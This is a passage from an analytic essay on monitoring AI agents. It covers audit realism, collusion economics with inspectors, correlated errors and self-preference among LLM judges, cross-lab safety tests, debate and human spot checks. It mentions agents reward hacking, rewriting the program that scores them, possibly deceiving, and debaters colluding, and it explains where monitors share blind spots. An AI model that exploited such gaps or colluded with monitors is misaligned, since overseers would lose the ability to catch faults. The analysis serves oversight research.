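In most of these tests, the experimenters could check the monitor's answer because they had set up the fault themselves. The results are therefore good evidence that some monitors can judge substance, at least when somebody has clearly written down what the task was. Every run in *ImpossibleBench* had passed its tests, so a check of formal compliance would have caught none of the faults, and the monitors had to compare the agent's work with its instructions.

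Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones because, as Sheshadri and colleagues point out, training a model narrowly on one behaviour may leave clearer internal traces than a fault that emerges gradually. Some planted faults may also be weaker than their labels suggest. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 *AuditBench* models before using them, and only 7 showed their supposed behaviour clearly enough to pass. If an agent failed to find the behaviour in one of the other six, the reason may be that the behaviour was weak.

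Test conversations also differ from ordinary use. *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) measured how easy it is to tell automated audits from real coding sessions. The audits' "realism win rate" was 4.6 per cent at first, and rose to 32.8 per cent when the auditor was given real instructions, tools and code. The models' rate of reward hacking did not change significantly, which is some reassurance that they had not been behaving better merely because the test looked artificial.

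Without a planted fault, people may disagree about whether there is a fault. *Misalignment classifiers*, an essay on why such monitors are hard to evaluate, notes that a wrong answer may be a deception or just a mistake. An agent that rewrites the program that scores it is a clear case. But if a developer asks an agent to review the research on a new drug and the agent leaves out an important study, it may have overlooked the study, judged it unreliable or wanted to finish sooner. A monitor can check whether the agent opened the papers it cites. To judge whether the review is fair, the monitor would have to know the research at least as well as the agent does, and no test exists to show whether its judgment was right.

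An overseer could try to estimate what the monitor misses by having people read a random sample of the runs it did not flag, much as the backcheckers in Gujarat repeated a sample of readings. The fault in Gujarat was so common that a modest sample exposed it. In the example above, only 10 of 97,912 unflagged actions are bad, so reviewers would have to read nearly 10,000 to expect to find one. They would also have to recognise it without a meter reading to check against.

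## When monitors share interests or blind spots

An overseer who doubts one monitor can add another. This achieves little if the party under review can buy the new monitor or win its sympathy, or if the new monitor makes the same mistakes as the old one. The two failures look alike from outside, since every monitor approves the faulty work. But they need different remedies, because a bigger reward for honesty may stop a monitor from hiding a fault but won't help it notice one.

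### The price of an honest report

In 1986 the economist Jean Tirole published a three-player model of collusion. A principal wants work done, an agent does it and knows something the principal doesn't, and a supervisor may find out what the agent knows. *A Three-Tier Agency Model with Collusive Auditing* (Suzuki, 2011) sets out a simple version.

Suppose a government pays a contractor to clean up polluted land. The job costs $6 million if the soil is easy to treat and $10 million if it is hard, and only the contractor knows which. To be sure of getting the job done, the government must pay $10 million, so a contractor with easy soil keeps an extra $4 million. The government therefore sends an inspector, who sometimes finds proof that the soil is easy. The inspector cannot forge this proof but can hide it.

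If the inspector reports the proof, the government pays the contractor $6 million instead of $10 million. The contractor would therefore pay up to $4 million for silence. Secret payments are awkward to arrange, so part of their value is lost. If 60 cents of each dollar reaches the inspector, a $4 million bribe is worth $2.4 million to the inspector, and the government must offer at least that much for the proof. It then spends $8.4 million in total and saves $1.6 million. If the whole bribe reached the inspector, the reward would have to be $4 million and the government would save nothing.

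The reward depends on what the report would cost the contractor, not on how hard the inspector works. This standard is demanding because a firm facing a $30 million judgment under the False Claims Act would pay up to $30 million to avoid it, while a whistleblower's usual share would be $4.5 million to $9 million. In the model, that share is enough only if no more than 15 to 30 per cent of the hush money would reach the whistleblower. The model leaves out conscience, which may also motivate real whistleblowers.

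Heavier penalties do not solve the problem. *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency* (Kofman and Lawarree, 1993) points out that a manager who faces a bigger punishment will offer the auditor a bigger bribe. If the contractor would also lose a licence worth $6 million, the inspector's silence would be worth $10 million to it, and the inspector's reward would have to rise to $6 million. Penalties still matter, because auditors in their model are useful only if the manager has a lot to lose, but the harshest possible penalty is not the best one.

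### When to send an outsider

Kofman and Lawarree compare internal auditors, who cost nothing but may collude, with external auditors, who are expensive but never collude. The best arrangement may be to use the internal auditor everywhere and send the external one at random.

The clean-up example shows why. Suppose the government sends an outside engineer to a quarter of the sites where the inspector reports nothing, and the engineer always finds whatever proof the inspector has hidden. A bribe now fails a quarter of the time, so the contractor will pay at most $3 million for silence. The inspector would receive $1.8 million of that, so the government can cut the reward from $2.4 million to $1.8 million.

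Suppose half of 80 sites have easy soil and the inspector finds proof at half of those. The government pays 20 rewards and saves $12 million on them. It sends the engineer to 15 of the other 60 sites. The visits are worth making if each costs less than $800,000, even if the engineer never finds anything the inspector missed. If the scheme works, the engineer will never catch a corrupt inspector either. A government looking for savings might then cancel the visits as a waste of money, which would make bribery profitable again.

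The model assumes that the external auditor is honest. That assumption does not fit Arthur Andersen, which was a separate firm from Enron but stood to earn years of fees from it.

Some inspectors would report honestly without any reward, but a government that cannot tell who they are has to pay them too. *On the optimality of allowing collusion* (Kofman and Lawarree, 1996) therefore suggests that tolerating some bribery can be better. If nine inspectors in ten are honest, a government that offers no reward saves an average of $3.6 million each time an inspector finds proof, compared with $1.6 million if it pays the $2.4 million reward. In this example, the reward is worth paying only if fewer than 40 per cent of inspectors are honest. But this reasoning suits a case where the only loss is money and the government picks the inspector, because a contractor who could choose would look for a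 dishonest one.

All of these remedies address a monitor that knows the truth and is tempted to hide it. They do not help when the monitor sincerely shares the agent's view or has missed the fault.

### The arithmetic of a shared blind spot

Suppose three monitors each catch 80 per cent of faults and their mistakes are unrelated. Each misses 20 per cent, so 0.8 per cent of faults (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2) get past all three.

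Now suppose that 10 per cent of faults are invisible to all three monitors, but each still catches 80 per cent overall. Out of every 100 faults, each monitor then catches 80 of the 90 visible ones and misses one in nine. The chance that all three miss a visible fault is (1/9)³, which adds about 0.1 per cent to the 10 per cent that none can see. Together they miss 10.1 per cent of faults, nearly 13 times as many as before.

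| Number of monitors | Missed by all, if mistakes are unrelated | Missed by all, if 10% of faults are invisible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 11.1% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 10.1% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 10.0% |

The monitors' individual scores don't reveal the problem, because each monitor catches 80 per cent of faults in both cases. An overseer could detect it by testing two monitors on known faults and counting how often both miss the same one. But the test has to include faults the monitors cannot see, and testers can only plant the kinds of fault they have thought of.

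### Do AI models make the same mistakes?

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models from a set of 71 on one public leaderboard both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had chosen at random among the wrong answers. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. The more accurate two models were, the more their errors coincided.

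Random choice is a low baseline, though. Many questions have one tempting wrong answer, and people would often pick the same one too.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) deals with part of this objection by allowing for how difficult the questions were. Kohli gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and Kohli counted their most common answer as correct.

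The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes:

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

The nine models supplied about as much information as two independent ones. At the same correlation, no number of models could supply more than about 2.6 independent votes. Human annotators supplied 5.8 by the same measure. That comparison favours people, because their majority defined the right answer and a model's "error" on an ambiguous sentence may be a reasonable reading.

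All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. In about half of these shared failures, the models wrongly saw a contradiction. The majority vote was right 72 per cent of the time, whereas independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94 per cent. Cleverer ways of combining the votes closed at most 11 per cent of that gap.

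The best single model did as well as the panel on these sentences and better on two similar sets. A panel can still be useful because an overseer may not know which model is best. The nine models averaged 67.5 per cent individually, so the panel did better than a model picked at random would on average.

Shared mistakes also distort how one model grades another. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine models grade, without an answer key, 39 models' written answers to difficult exam questions. They measured similarity by how often two models' answers agreed beyond what their accuracy would predict. Judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and score. Controlling for accuracy reduced the correlation to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge.

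For example, a large Qwen model marked 71 per cent of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67 per cent of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the same questions (51 per cent, against 41 per cent for the small Qwen model).

Kim and colleagues explain how this can happen without favouritism. A judge that has the wrong answer to a question will pass every model that gives the same answer and fail a better model that answers correctly. An AI monitor weaker than the agent it checks may therefore wrongly flag good work as well as miss bad work.

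Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models with others of similar ability from different developers, and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. These models date from 2024 or earlier, so the trend may have changed. But Kohli's panel included newer models, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5, and their errors were still heavily correlated.

### Models that favour their own work

An AI monitor may be more lenient with some agents than with others, even though it takes no bribes. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) had 12 models judge their own and one another's work, including programs that could be tested automatically for correctness. They compared how often each judge wrongly passed its own failures with how often it wrongly passed those of unrelated models. A ratio of 1 between the two rates means no self-preference.

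| Judge | Ratio, programming | Ratio, medical advice | Correct verdicts, programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.2 | 1.5 | 97% |
| GPT-oss-120B | 6.0 | 1.0 | 91% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 95% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.3 | 0.7 | 79% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.0 | 1.1 | 77% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 0.8 | 1.1 | 65% |

GPT-5 was the most accurate judge and seldom passed other models' failures, so even moderate leniency towards its own produces a large ratio. This leniency may reflect a blind spot, since a model that submits a faulty program has presumably not noticed the fault and may miss it again as the judge. Pombal and colleagues checked whether GPT-5's failures were harder for everyone to spot. Its ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in three of four difficulty bands and fell to zero in the easiest, so general difficulty is an unlikely explanation. The failures could still be especially hard for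 GPT-5 to spot.

A model acting as a judge can also favour answers from other models in its family. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested this with judges from four model families, which chose between pairs of answers they had not written. Each family's answers got 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from a judge in the same family than from the other judges. The effect remained after the researchers controlled for which answer people preferred. Much of it seems to come from familiarity, because judges found text from their own family about twice as predictable, and adjusting for this removed 61 per cent of the effect.

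Hiding which model wrote an answer does very little to reduce a judge's bias towards its own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, every judge ranked its own answer more favourably than outside judges did, and hiding authorship removed only about 8 per cent of the bias.

Other studies found weaker or opposite effects. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found no significant family preference for any of three models that wrote answers. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Gemma and Llama judges favoured their own families by 3.8 and 2.6 percentage points, but a Qwen judge was 2.8 points harsher on its own family than the other judges were. Self-preference varies with the model and the task, so an overseer has to measure it for each pairing. Correlated error has been found more consistently and is probably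 more serious for a panel, because it remains even when no judge favours any model.

### Monitors from rival developers

A company has little reason to protect a rival's model. In summer 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models and published the results. Both companies relaxed some of their safeguards for the tests. OpenAI (2025) reported that Anthropic's Claude models were good at resisting attempts to extract secret instructions, but did less well than OpenAI's reasoning models against prompts designed to defeat their safety training. The Claude models also declined to answer up to 70 per cent of the questions in tests of how often models invent facts.

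Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that Anthropic found OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini helped with misuse more readily than its o3 model, including by giving detailed instructions for making drugs.

Both companies thus published unflattering findings about a competitor, which suggests that the exchange reduced the problem of shared interests. But a rival may be too harsh, and in one test an automatic grader's errors at first made Claude look worse than o3. Two companies that expect to test each other every year could also learn to go easy on each other, as inspectors and factory managers do. Both would lose if the public stopped trusting AI altogether. The exchange was voluntary, and OpenAI tested Claude through the same kind of connection paying customers use, so it could not have seen what Anthropic's models did inside the company.

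The evidence on shared errors is less encouraging. OpenAI wrote that the weaknesses Anthropic found generally matched its own research priorities, although some of Anthropic's scenarios, such as those on whistleblowing, were less familiar. Simply using a rival's model as the monitor may add little. In Kim and colleagues' data, models from different companies made matching errors far more often than chance would predict. Having the same developer raised the rate of matching errors by only 6.6 percentage points on one leaderboard and 2.2 on the other.

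Pombal and colleagues found that a committee of five models from different families was less biased than its members and at least as accurate, but it did not eliminate self-preference. The quality of the judges mattered more than the variety of families.

### Different evidence and different methods

A more direct remedy for shared errors is to add a monitor that works differently. In the earlier example, three monitors miss 10.1 per cent of faults. A fourth monitor of the same kind, which also catches 80 per cent, would lower this only to 10.0 per cent. A crude check that catches half of the invisible faults and nothing else would lower it to 5.1 per cent. On its own, that check catches only 5 per cent of all faults, so an overseer who compared individual scores would choose the fourth similar monitor instead.

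Such a check may need different evidence. In Gujarat, for example, measuring the volume of wastewater would expose a factory that diluted its waste to pass. Or the check may need a different method, such as the simple program that was better than the AI monitor at catching known tricks in Kezendirane's experiment.

Goel and colleagues provide indirect evidence that difference is valuable in itself. They used small models' answers to train larger ones, and the larger models improved more on tasks where the two had differed more at the start. The correlation remained after they allowed for the gap in accuracy, but it was much weaker. Using different evidence or methods doesn't change anyone's interests, however, and a developer that runs all the checks can still ignore the results.

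### Debate before a judge

In a debate, two AI models argue for opposite conclusions and a judge, human or AI, decides who is right. Each debater's reward depends on winning, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. This is designed to give the debaters opposing interests, even if they are copies of one model. Suzuki describes a similar arrangement for human agents. If two contractors know the same facts about the soil, the government can compare their reports in a way that makes telling the truth the best choice for each. The contractors must not be able to agree on a story beforehand. Neither must the debaters, who may find it easier to collude if they will meet again.

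Debate should help with mistakes that a monitor could recognise once somebody pointed them out. For example, an opponent might have persuaded Kezendirane's AI monitor that padding the order list was manipulation and not just unfinished work. Debate helps much less with blind spots that both debaters share, because neither will mention a fault they can't see.

The judge is another weakness of debate. When Awuni and colleagues swapped the order in which their AI judges saw two answers, the judges reversed their choice for 55 per cent of the pairs. If debate judges behaved like this, the speaking order could decide the outcome more often than the arguments. Goel and colleagues call debate a promising form of oversight but leave for future work how similarity between models affects it.

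### Human spot checks

People make different mistakes from AI models, so human checks can reduce shared error, but they reduce shared interests only if the people doing the checking do not depend on the developer. An engineer who wrote the monitor's instructions may also overlook the same problems that the instructions omit.

Kim and colleagues recommend using correct answers from an outside source to measure each judge's error rate separately for each model it judges. This takes a lot of human work, and AI judges can save only part of it. Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that if a judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no method for correcting its bias can cut the number of correct answers needed by more than half. People also disagree with each other, as in Awuni and colleagues' study, where two researchers compared 400 pairs of answers and agreed on only about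 two thirds of them.

Some human checks should go to work that every monitor has approved, because monitors can share blind spots. Kohli's nine models were unanimous on 319 pairs of sentences and wrong on about 29 of them. An overseer who sends people only the cases on which monitors disagree, because human time is scarce, would miss such errors.
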